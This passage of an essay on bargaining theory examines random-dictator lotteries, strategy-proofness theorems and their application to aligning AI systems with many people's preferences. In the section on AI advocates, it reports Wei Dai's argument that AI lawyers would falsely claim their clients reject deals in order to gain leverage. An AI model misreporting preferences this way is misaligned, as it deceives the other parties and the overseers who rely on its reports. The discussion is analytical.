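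Measuring gains from the worst point, which combines each party's worst payoff on the Pareto frontier, would not solve the problem. H is on the frontier because nothing else is as good for the second party. Including H lowers the worst point to (−1, 0), which moves the Nash solution from C to about (0.63, 0.72). H has no effect on a status quo that the designer specified in advance.

### False favourites

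The second party doesn't have to want H. If it really dislikes H but reports a value of 1.01, the calculation produces the same compromise, which is actually worth 0.75 to that party instead of 0.64. The lie doesn't hurt the party, because nobody holds the lottery and the compromise never includes H.

The designer could make the lie risky by sometimes actually holding the lottery. If H is truly worth 0 to the second party, the designer would have to do this about 19% of the time to make the lie unprofitable. If H is truly worth 0.9, the designer would have to do it about 69% of the time, which would lose most of the benefit of bargaining.

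The first party can respond by lying too. Suppose it claims that its favourite is an option worth 1.01 to itself and −1 to the second party. The random-dictator point then falls to almost (0, 0), and the Nash solution is C, which is better for the first party than the honest result and worse for the second. But if the second party could claim to want something worth −3 to the first, the deal would be about (0.62, 0.72). When both parties lie, the result depends on how much harm each can plausibly pretend to want, so threats return in the form of false preferences.

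A party can also gain by understating how much an outcome would hurt it. If the first party reports that H is worth −0.05 to it instead of −1, its payoff rises from 0.56 to 0.79. It must still report that H is slightly worse than the second party's old favourite, or the compromise might include H.

People whose ideals lie along a line can exaggerate too, since with squared losses the Nash solution is the mean of the reported ideals. Suppose two of the three people sharing an office want 18°C and the third wants 21°C. If all three report honestly, the result is 19°C. If the third person claims to want 27°C, the mean rises to 21°C. The other two can respond by each claiming to want 13.5°C, which lowers the mean to 18°C. If 27°C is the highest possible setting, the third person cannot raise the mean again and ends up worse off than if everyone had been honest.

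### Lying about the compromise

The second party can also gain by reporting its favourite honestly but understating the value of C:

| Reported value of C | Chance of C | First party's true payoff | Second party's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 90% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Just above 0.1 | 56% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Below 0.1 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

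This lie is less dangerous than a false favourite. It can't push the first party below 0.5, because the random-dictator point depends only on the parties' favourites and the first party's honest valuation of them. It can also backfire, because if the reported value of C is too low, there seems to be nothing to bargain over and the parties are left with the coin toss.

### The price of strategy-proofness

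A rule is *strategy-proof* if no party can gain by misreporting its preferences. The random-dictator lottery is strategy-proof if each party has a single favourite. A party's report matters only if the draw selects that party, and naming anything other than its favourite would then give it a worse outcome.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that assign a probability to each of a finite number of options based on voters' rankings, without ties. He proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of simpler rules, each of which either ignores all voters but one or can select only two fixed options. For example, drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is strategy-proof, but it may select an option that everyone ranks below some third option. If there are at least three options, and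 a strategy-proof rule can never select an option that everyone ranks below some other option, the rule must be a random-dictator lottery with fixed probabilities.

Nash bargaining uses utilities as well as rankings, so Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover it. Hylland extended the result to utilities in an unpublished paper, and Dutta, Peters and Sen gave a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (2005). The theorem assumes a finite set of at least three options and voters who each have a unique favourite but may otherwise have any utilities. A rule satisfies *unanimity* if it is certain to select an option that is everyone's favourite. Such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a random-dictator lottery in which each voter's chance of being the dictator doesn't depend on what the voters report.

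The Nash solution from the random-dictator point satisfies unanimity, but it often gives some probability to options that are nobody's favourite. It therefore can't be strategy-proof when there are three or more options, and neither can any other rule that satisfies unanimity and sometimes improves on the lottery. With only two options, the Nash solution is the lottery itself, so it is strategy-proof.

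*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent description of strategy-proofness: a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it gives each party its favorite result from a menu determined by the other parties' reports. In the example with C, the second party's menu includes every result in the table above. It would pick the one with a 56% chance of C, but an honest report gets it the one with a 90% chance.

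Keeping the rule strategy-proof can leave every voter worse off. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. The random-dictator lottery never selects that second choice, even if every voter likes it almost as much as their favourite. Switching to another lottery based on rankings doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, if a strategy-proof rule never leaves the voters with a lottery they would all exchange for another, it must make one voter dictator.

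There are a few ways around these theorems. Dutta and colleagues show that other strategy-proof rules exist if utilities can differ only in steps of some minimum size, but if a sequence of such rules converges as the steps shrink, it converges to a random-dictator lottery. When the options lie on a line, the group can choose the median ideal, because someone already above the median can't raise it by claiming a higher ideal. But in the shared office, choosing the median sets the thermostat at 18°C and gives the outnumbered person nothing.

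*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that when voters can rank options as tied, no extension of the random-dictator lottery is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker form of strategy-proofness.

### Asking for honesty only on average

Strategy-proofness requires honest reporting to be each party's best choice whatever the others report. A weaker standard, *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, requires it to be best only on average, given what the party believes about the others.

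*Efficient Compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) applies this standard to a problem with the same structure as the example with C. One partner prefers Italian food to English and English to Chinese, and the other has the opposite ranking. Neither knows how much the other values the English restaurant. Börgers and Postl call a rule efficient if it picks the English restaurant whenever its weighted total utility is higher than that of either favourite. They prove that no such rule makes honesty the best policy unless it gives one partner's preferences no weight. But in their numerical results, the best rules that do induce honesty lose surprisingly little compared with an efficient rule. Under these rules, a partner who wants a better chance of the compromise must accept a lower chance of their favourite.

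*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) extends the negative result to any number of parties and options, and to preferences that are correlated between parties. Its proof relies on a party's temptation to report 1 for its best option and 0 for its worst, whatever their true values. Under the Nash solution, a party gains nothing by multiplying all its utilities by ten, but it can gain by changing how its middle options compare with its best and worst.

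*Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) proves that a rule that induces honesty and satisfies a continuity condition can take into account only how parties rank the outcomes, not how strongly they prefer them. This holds even if the designer can rule out some preferences beforehand. Distinguishing a good compromise from a bad one requires knowing how strong each party's preferences are, so a designer who wants to use that information generally has to tolerate some lying.

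### Strategy-proof alignment of an AI model

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the random-dictator lottery to an AI model whose answers affect many people. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of the model's choices. A random dictatorship picks a person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and runs the model that suits that person best. They prove that this method is strategy-proof and that a single model can reproduce its average effects, exactly or as closely as one likes, by randomizing its answers.

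They also prove that for any fraction, however small, there are preferences for which the lottery achieves no more than that fraction of the greatest possible total welfare, unless the total counts only one person's welfare. This happens when a large majority slightly prefers an answer that would badly hurt a few people. If 99 of 100 people mildly favour the harmful answer, the lottery selects it 99% of the time.

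This worst case did not occur in the data on human preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. In those data, the lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total utility. The theorem and the data both compare total utilities, so they matter only to someone who accepts that different parties' utilities can be measured in a common unit.

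The model allows only some kinds of preferences, so Gibbard's conclusion doesn't apply in full. For example, deciding each question by majority vote is also strategy-proof. Under the model's assumptions, the lottery is also closer to current practice than it sounds. Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of answers without recording who made each choice. In the model, this has the same average effect as answering each question as a randomly chosen rater would.

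### Limiting what a dictator may choose

The most direct remedy for hostile favourites is to bar dictators from some outcomes. If no dictator may leave another party with less than 0, the second party can't choose H, and the random-dictator point returns to (0.5, 0.5). Applying this limit only to the final deal is not enough, because the deal that H produced, (0.56, 0.75), leaves both parties above 0.

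The designer then has to justify the limit. If the limit is what each party would get from doing nothing, the designer needs a status quo after all. A list of forbidden acts, such as violence, avoids that need but requires a prior judgment about people's rights.

A limit based on reported utilities also gives the parties a new reason to lie. The first party could claim that every outcome except its favourite leaves it below the limit. The second party would then have to choose that outcome even as dictator, leaving nothing to negotiate.

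Wojtowicz and colleagues consider using limits differently, to maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone some minimum. One minimum they suggest is each person's payoff from the random-dictator lottery. This scheme would avoid the lottery's worst losses of welfare. But the result would again depend on how strongly people say they feel, so they could do worse by being honest than by misreporting.

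In a test with other minimums on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot responses, the approach removed the worst harms but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. The loss came from a small number of people whose protection conflicted with what others wanted.

### Ignoring preferences about other people's experiences

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed removing hostile preferences from the baseline by bargaining twice. The first round uses altered utilities. Let xᵢ stand for person i's own experiences, x₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and y for facts that nobody can observe directly. Person i's altered utility is

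Dᵢuᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible experiences x′ of the others

In the first round, person i's modified utility function evaluates each outcome as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as person i would like them to be. Someone who wants an enemy to suffer therefore gains nothing in this round from outcomes in which the enemy suffers. The result of the first round becomes the disagreement point for a second round, which uses people's original utilities.

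Kosoy's first round starts from a disagreement point at which everyone dies, but one could alter the dictators' utilities in a lottery in the same way. H differs from the second party's old favourite only in that it humiliates the first party. With altered utilities, the second party would be indifferent between the two, and random priority would let the first party choose the old favourite. In the original utilities, the random-dictator point would again be (0.5, 0.5), and the Nash solution would be about (0.81, 0.64).

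The alteration excludes kind preferences as well as malicious ones from the first round, although kind preferences count again in the second. It also assumes that one person's experiences can vary independently of everyone else's. That might be reasonable if an AI system could give each person their own surroundings, but not if people have to share a building or a climate.

The alteration may also miss some malicious preferences. A person could want their own experiences to include a detailed simulation of an enemy suffering, and the simulation might itself be able to suffer. The alteration also does nothing to prevent lying, since a party could present a hostile preference as one about its own experiences.

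### AI advocates

To deal with lying, Kosoy suggested giving each person an "AI lawyer" that would learn their true preferences and then make the best possible case for them. Nobody would have a reason to lie to their own lawyer, and people who are good at strategy would have no advantage. Kosoy acknowledged that the lawyers would not produce the ideal bargaining solution.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie as their clients. In Kosoy's version, everyone dies if the parties can't agree. A lawyer could falsely claim that its client would rather die than accept certain deals, hoping to rule them out and get a better one. Only the risk of ruling out every deal would restrain it. Dai concluded that if the lawyers balance this risk optimally against the gain from lying, there must be some chance that everyone dies. The lawyers would lie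 more if the real fallback were milder.

With the random-dictator lottery as the fallback, lies can't lead to such a disaster, because the lottery is always available. A party that overstates its case risks the loss shown in the table above, where reporting too low a value for C leaves it with 0.5 instead of 0.78. A party that names a false favourite runs no such risk unless the lottery is actually held.

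Kosoy also considered learning people's values from behaviour that predates the system, when nobody had a reason to mislead it, but such data might not contain enough information.

### Strategic voters under the Nash Lottery

Heitzig and Simmons studied strategic voting under their Nash Lottery, which measures gains from a rating of zero. Any group of voters can protect its favourite by rating every other option zero. This guarantees the favourite a chance at least equal to the group's share of the electorate, whatever the other voters do. Voters have no reason to rate their favourite below the maximum, but they usually have a reason to underrate everything else.

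They then analysed two equal factions with opposed favourites and a compromise that both prefer to a coin toss, treating each faction as a single player. Suppose the compromise, C, is worth 0.9 to the first faction and 0.6 to the second. Honest ratings make C the certain winner. If the first faction is honest, the second can lower its rating of C to just above 0.1 and get 0.78, while the first gets 0.5. This matches the most profitable lie in the table above.

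If both factions are strategic, there are several equilibria, in which neither faction can gain by changing its ratings alone:

- Both rate C at exactly 0.5, and C wins for certain.
- One faction rates C below 0.5, and the other raises its rating just enough to keep C in play. The result is a lottery between C and the first of these factions' favourite.
- The first faction rates C below 0.4 and the second rates it below 0.1, and the result is a coin toss between their favourites.

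Heitzig and Simmons regard the first equilibrium as the natural one to coordinate on, since it gives the highest total utility. Strategic voting can therefore produce the same compromise as honest voting, but the rule also allows the factions to end up with the coin toss.

In simulations of ten voting methods, strategic voters gained no clear advantage over "lazy" ones. This is weak evidence that honesty is safe, because lazy voters under the Nash Lottery gave their favourite the maximum rating and everything else zero, which is an extreme understatement of how much they valued every compromise.

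## Why should a lottery over control be the fallback?

There are two main arguments for making a lottery over control the fallback. The first is a prediction that without a deal, one party will end up in control, and nobody yet knows which. On this view, a party's chance of winning the lottery depends on its power. The second is a moral claim that people equally entitled to decide should have equal chances of deciding, so the chances depend on entitlement rather than power.

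### When one side would win control

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if they are evenly matched, each expects 50 from the race. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects and others that the ecologists care about least. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this agreement at about 60, so both would prefer it to the race.

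In general, Tomasik sets a faction's fallback at 100 times its chance of winning. This is the random-dictator point for factions that get nothing from each other's victories. In one example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the Pareto frontier is

ecologists' payoff = 100 − (welfarists' payoff)² / 100

The unweighted Nash solution gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33. Power affects this result only through the fallback. If the exponents were also 0.8 and 0.2, the payoffs would be about 93 and 26.

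Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal between the United States and China, made before either knows whether AI will give it a decisive advantage. Suppose the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. Every tenfold increase is then equally valuable, and a country with probability p of winning has an expected utility of 4p. At even odds, the gamble is worth as much to each country as 100 units for certain, while an even split would give each 5,000.

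The amount left to share is what remains after each country receives just enough to match its gamble:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its gamble is worth | The other side's gamble is worth | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both countries would accept an even split until the stronger side's chance of winning control passed about 92%. The Nash solution gives the weaker side less than an even split. When the stronger side's chance is 90% and the weights are equal, it gets about 8,850 units and the weaker side gets about 1,150.

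These large gains come from the assumption about utility. If utility were proportional to resources, the gamble at even odds would be worth about 5,000 units to each country, so an even split would gain them nothing.

Forethought argues that the countries should settle early. Suppose the odds are even today, but news tomorrow will make one country or the other a 90% favourite. Waiting would reduce the amount left to share from 9,800 to 6,016. More generally, if both sides update rationally on the same information, they should expect this amount to shrink. A country that is ahead may want to hold out, but the other can offer it a larger share to settle now.

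However, the eventual winner might break the agreement. Forethought suggests that the countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither can ever defect decisively, or build AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their own makers. It is more hopeful than not about these arrangements, but uncertain whether they would work. Without them, a promise of 5,000 units might be worth little more than the gamble.

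### Costs, odds and power

A real struggle for control uses up resources and a lottery doesn't, so the true fallback is worse than the lottery. The same is true in Esteban and Sákovics's model of a fight over a prize.

Tomasik's two movements show when leaving out the costs matters. With even odds and the same frontier as before, the unweighted Nash solutions are:

| Fallback | Welfarists | Ecologists |
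|---|---|---|
| Free lottery | 61 | 63 |
| Fight that costs each side 10 | 60 | 64 |
| Fight that costs the welfarists 5 and the ecologists 20 | 66 | 57 |

Equal costs hardly change the deal here, but unequal costs help the side that would suffer less. A designer might leave out these costs to avoid rewarding a party for its ability to hurt others. That is a reasonable choice, but the baseline is then no longer a prediction of what would happen without a deal.

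The parties must also agree on the odds. If each movement thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will refuse any deal worth less than 70 to it, and no deal on this frontier gives both sides more than about 62. Tomasik lists such disagreements among possible reasons why animals and states fight. Two bull seals of equal strength could divide a harem of 100 cows without injuring each other, but only if both recognised that they were equally strong.

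Tomasik accepts that a deal based on this prediction favours the powerful. He notes that our intuitions about fairness give everyone an equal say, but writes that there seems to be no way to avoid weighting compromises by power. On this view, animals and future people have no chance of winning, so the deal reflects their interests only as far as the competing factions care about them.

It is also hard to predict what a winner would do when it is indifferent between options. In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction wants only paperclips and the other only staples. The staple faction could design its staples to hold paperclips, but by default it wouldn't bother, so it can offer to do so in exchange for a larger share of resources. If random priority breaks ties, the paperclip faction gets these staples even in the fallback, because the staple faction is indifferent to the design. Random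 priority therefore removes a bargaining chip the staple faction would have in a real negotiation.

The predictive argument is strongest for rivals in a winner-takes-all race. If failed talks would probably leave several powers each holding some territory, that division should be the fallback. The argument doesn't apply to the moral theories that one person finds plausible, because there is no actual struggle for control between them to predict.

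### Equal claims and equal chances

In Babaioff and Feige's room problem, the students share the rent equally and are equally entitled to a room, and random priority treats them alike. An example with three students shows what can happen when a solution may leave someone with less than random priority would. With one choice of numbers for their example, the students value the rooms as follows:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
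|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Students 1 and 2 both want room 1, while student 3 wants a room that nobody else wants. Random priority is worth 50 to each of the first two and 60 to the third. A common alternative is to use *envy-free* payments, under which no student prefers another's room and payment to their own. One such solution gives each student the room with their own number, charges student 1 about 47, and pays the other two about 23 each. The total value rises from 160 to 170 and student 3's payoff rises to 83, but students 1 and 2 get only about 43 each, less than they would get from random priority.

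Equal claims to a room are a good reason to give everyone an equal chance to pick first. A lottery over control needs a stronger premise, because the winner decides what happens to everyone. No student has a claim to decide how the others live, so it is unclear why each should have a one-in-three chance of doing so. The humiliating option H, which the second party would have imposed as dictator, is something a person might want but have no right to choose.

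Equal treatment doesn't require the lottery either, since people are also treated alike when they get equal shares or equal numbers of vetoes, or when every option has an equal chance. Babaioff and Feige hold that a solution can be fair only relative to a given set of options and their given probabilities, so they assume the lottery rather than derive it from equality.

### Who counts, and for how much?

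The designer must decide who takes part in the lottery. For an AI system that serves many people, Kosoy would include only those alive when it is launched. She argues that the system can reliably identify only existing people, and that only they have to agree to the launch. Future people would be treated well to the extent that existing people want this.

Another participant asked what would happen if 90% of people wanted to give future people a say later, but the other 10% refused to give up any of their power. Kosoy answered that the 10% would keep roughly 10% of the power forever, and that she would accept this to gain their support. These reasons are about what is feasible and whose consent is needed. Someone who believes that future people or animals have equal claims would have to include them in the lottery and find a way to decide what their favourite outcomes are.

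The result also shouldn't depend on how we divide the parties. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a person who considers 99 moral theories. The first 98 have a credence of 1% each, and all rank option A best and option B worst. The last has a credence of 2% and ranks them the other way round. If this person follows the most credible theory, they will choose B.

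If the lottery is weighted by credence, A has a 98% chance whether we count the first 98 theories separately or as one. If every theory had an equal chance instead, counting those 98 as one would reduce A's chance from 99% to 50%.

Bargaining has the same problem if every party has equal weight. In the example with the compromise option C, suppose the second party registers as two parties with identical preferences. The random-dictator point then moves from (½, ½) to (⅓, ⅔), and the Nash solution moves from about (0.81, 0.64) to about (0.47, 0.79). To prevent this, the two copies must split the original party's probability in the lottery and its exponent in the Nash product.

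Two people who agree are not copies in this sense. Each has their own claim, so together they should have two chances. The rule is therefore easy to apply to individuals but harder for countries or other groups, which can merge or divide.

### A chance of everything or a certain share

If the parties are dividing money or other resources, the designer could give each party control over a share instead of a chance to control everything. For two parties with equal claims, the better fallback depends on how a party's utility grows with its share, s:

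| Utility of share s | Half for certain | Coin toss for everything |
|---|---|---|
| √s | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| s² | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row describes a faction that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, a case Tomasik considers rare. Such a faction would rather gamble for all the matter in the future than be guaranteed half of it.

When resources come in indivisible units, Lloyd proposes a separate lottery for each unit. As the units get smaller, the result approaches a proportional division. With square-root utility and equal chances, each party's expected utility rises quickly with the number of lotteries:

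| Number of separate lotteries | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| Certain division | 0.71 |

Most of the loss comes from staking everything on a single draw, so even a few separate lotteries are much better than one.

A worse fallback doesn't always lead to a different compromise. If both parties have square-root utility, equal chances and equal weights, the Nash solution with a coin toss as the fallback is an even split, which is also what they would have with divided control. The choice of fallback matters when the parties differ in how much they dislike risk.

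Lloyd describes a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories' utilities are proportional to the money their causes receive, the Nash solution from the random-dictator point gives 60% of the money to global health. If the first theory's utility is instead the square root of health's share, it would accept 36% for certain in place of a 60% chance of everything. This weaker bargaining position reduces its share in the weighted Nash solution to about 50%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should receive less money because it is averse to risk.

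The objection is fair, but the lottery is only partly responsible. The Nash product itself favours parties that tolerate risk, and measuring gains from the worst point would reduce the health theory's share further, to about 43%. If each theory controls its own share of the money, the result is 60% again, because neither can gain by trading. Where trade is possible, the Nash product could again penalise the more risk-averse theory.

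Lloyd therefore replaces the Nash product too. His rule, *position maximin*, considers the efficient deals that leave no party below the fallback. A party's score for a deal is the fraction of these deals that it likes no better than that deal. The rule selects the deal whose lowest score is highest. It can include theories that do not judge lotteries by expected utility, but like Echenique and Núñez's rule, it depends on how we measure the set of deals. Lloyd assumes that each resource has a privileged scale, such as hours rather than hours squared.

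Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the Nash product but also start from divided control. They compare moral theories to people in a market, each of whom owns a fair share of the agent's resources and may spend or trade it. On their view, Jane, who is torn between donating to a deworming programme and to local soup kitchens, should split her money in proportion to her credences. They point out that some large donors already seem to work this way.

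Separate shares also avoid the deadlock that arises when the lottery is the baseline and one theory is indifferent between the options. For example, George can buy his dream car or donate the money to save a child's life. He has high credence in a common-sense theory that permits either, and some credence in a theory that requires him to donate. Kaczmarek and colleagues would allow him to donate all the money, or only the fraction that matches his credence in the demanding theory.

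Divided control can be much worse than a lottery when the parties' actions interfere with each other. In the flooded mine example, giraffes are in one shaft and canaries are in the other. Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill all the animals, which is worse on both moral views than a lottery over which shaft to block. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore use the lottery there, as they do in the trolley case.

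Replying to a comment on his earlier essay about this approach, Plant was not convinced by the random-dictator point, because theories would probably prefer trading over time to drawing lots. The commenter's own concern was that the bargaining should determine a theory's share of resources instead of starting from an assumed share. Plant thought it natural that someone who is 80% confident in a theory should give it 80% of their resources.

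Rethink Priorities found with its Moral Parliament Tool that when two theories have different priorities, giving each a separate share often leaves few worthwhile deals. That isn't a reason to prefer the lottery, because the parties have less need of a bargain when an even division is already good for everyone.

### Baselines for one AI system

When an AI system has to serve many people, one possible baseline is the outcome each person could guarantee themselves no matter what everyone else did. Kosoy objected that, for any one person, this means a world in which all other humans try to make that person's life as bad as possible. A commenter defended the baseline, arguing that nobody could end up worse off than it and that people may accept more deals when they see how bad the alternative is. Kosoy replied that for most people, not existing would be at least about as good as this baseline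 and could be far better.

She also rejects a world without humans as the baseline. If even one person wanted nobody to exist, that person would refuse every alternative, and the empty world would count as the best possible outcome.

Her own proposal is to build up the baseline from smaller groups:

1. For one person, choose that person's favourite outcome.
2. For a larger group, imagine for each member in turn that this member does not exist, and find what the method would choose for the others.
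3. Set each person's disagreement payoff at the lowest payoff that any of these choices would give them.
4. Choose the Nash solution from that disagreement point.

Kosoy illustrates the method with a group of selfish people, who each care only about whether they themselves exist, and one person who wants as few people as possible to exist. With 99 selfish people, different baselines give these results:

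| Baseline | Each selfish person's chance of existing |
|---|---|
| World without humans | 0% |
| Kosoy's proposal | 99% |
| Random-dictator point, with random priority for ties | 50% |
| Random-dictator point, if the selfish people slightly prefer the others like them to exist | 99% |

The third row is a serious problem for the random-dictator point. A selfish dictator doesn't care who else exists and leaves that choice to the people drawn later. Each selfish person then survives only if they are drawn before the hostile person, which has a one-half chance of happening. If the selfish people cared even slightly about one another, any of them would save all 99 as dictator, and the lottery would match Kosoy's result.

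Kosoy's method is much harder to compute than the random-dictator point, which requires only each person's favourite outcome. Kosoy's method removes people one at a time and then repeats the process, so it has to solve a bargaining problem for every possible subgroup. With 30 people, there are more than a billion subgroups.

A critic in the same discussion objected to treating people as if they did not exist, even in a calculation. Kosoy offered a variant in which the person left out still exists, but the others choose without regard to that person's preferences. This can give a person a disagreement payoff worse than death if others are hostile to them. She thought the variant would still give nobody a reason to make threats.

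In her separate proposal to bargain twice, Kosoy uses everyone's death as the baseline because she assumes that another AI will destroy humanity if people fail to build one that serves their values. This baseline guarantees everyone an outcome at least as good as death.

It also brings back the problem of the person who prefers an empty world, so Kosoy suggests the designer might have to filter out some extreme preferences. She adds that under the Nash solution, an infamous person whom millions want to hurt might get an outcome only a little better than death. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would probably protect that person better, because nobody else could get a larger fraction of their possible gain than that person does.

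Another forum comment suggests using the random-dictator point when a voting rule or an AI system chooses for everyone. In an ordinary game, the rules list each player's actions, so we can work out what each player could secure alone. When a rule or system chooses for them, there is no such list, but we can still ask what would be best for a randomly chosen participant. The comment adds that an equal division is another natural baseline if the problem is to divide resources.

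With the lottery as the baseline, one person who wants an empty world can't block every deal, but they could be drawn as dictator and get their wish. If one person in a million would choose extinction, the lottery carries a one-in-a-million risk of it. Bargaining removes that risk only if those people would accept something else in exchange. A designer who finds the risk unacceptable has to exclude some people or some outcomes, as Kosoy does, and the principle of giving everyone an equal chance can't justify that exclusion.

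### Does needing a baseline count against bargaining?

The commenter who questioned Plant about shares thought the random-dictator point seemed natural for many decisions, but still saw the need for any disagreement point as a disadvantage of bargaining.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which uses the Nash product to combine people's values, treats this as a minor matter. It argues that assigning utilities to a disagreement point, a sort of "null action", is much like assigning them to any other action, and that a designer can simply stipulate them. This may answer a worry about measurement, but it doesn't tell us which null action to choose. Shiller's example shows that this choice can reverse the decision, so whoever makes it may be deciding the result.

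The commenter's objection is strong if we already have a common unit of utility, such as money, and can add up everyone's utility. Without one, giving up the baseline means giving up one of Nash's axioms.

Writers also disagree about what counts as a good reason for choosing a baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge a baseline by the answers it leads to. Lloyd resists this and, like Kaczmarek and colleagues, derives his baseline from the idea of fair shares. Both methods are legitimate, but if we choose the lottery because it handles certain cases well, we can't count those cases as independent evidence for it.
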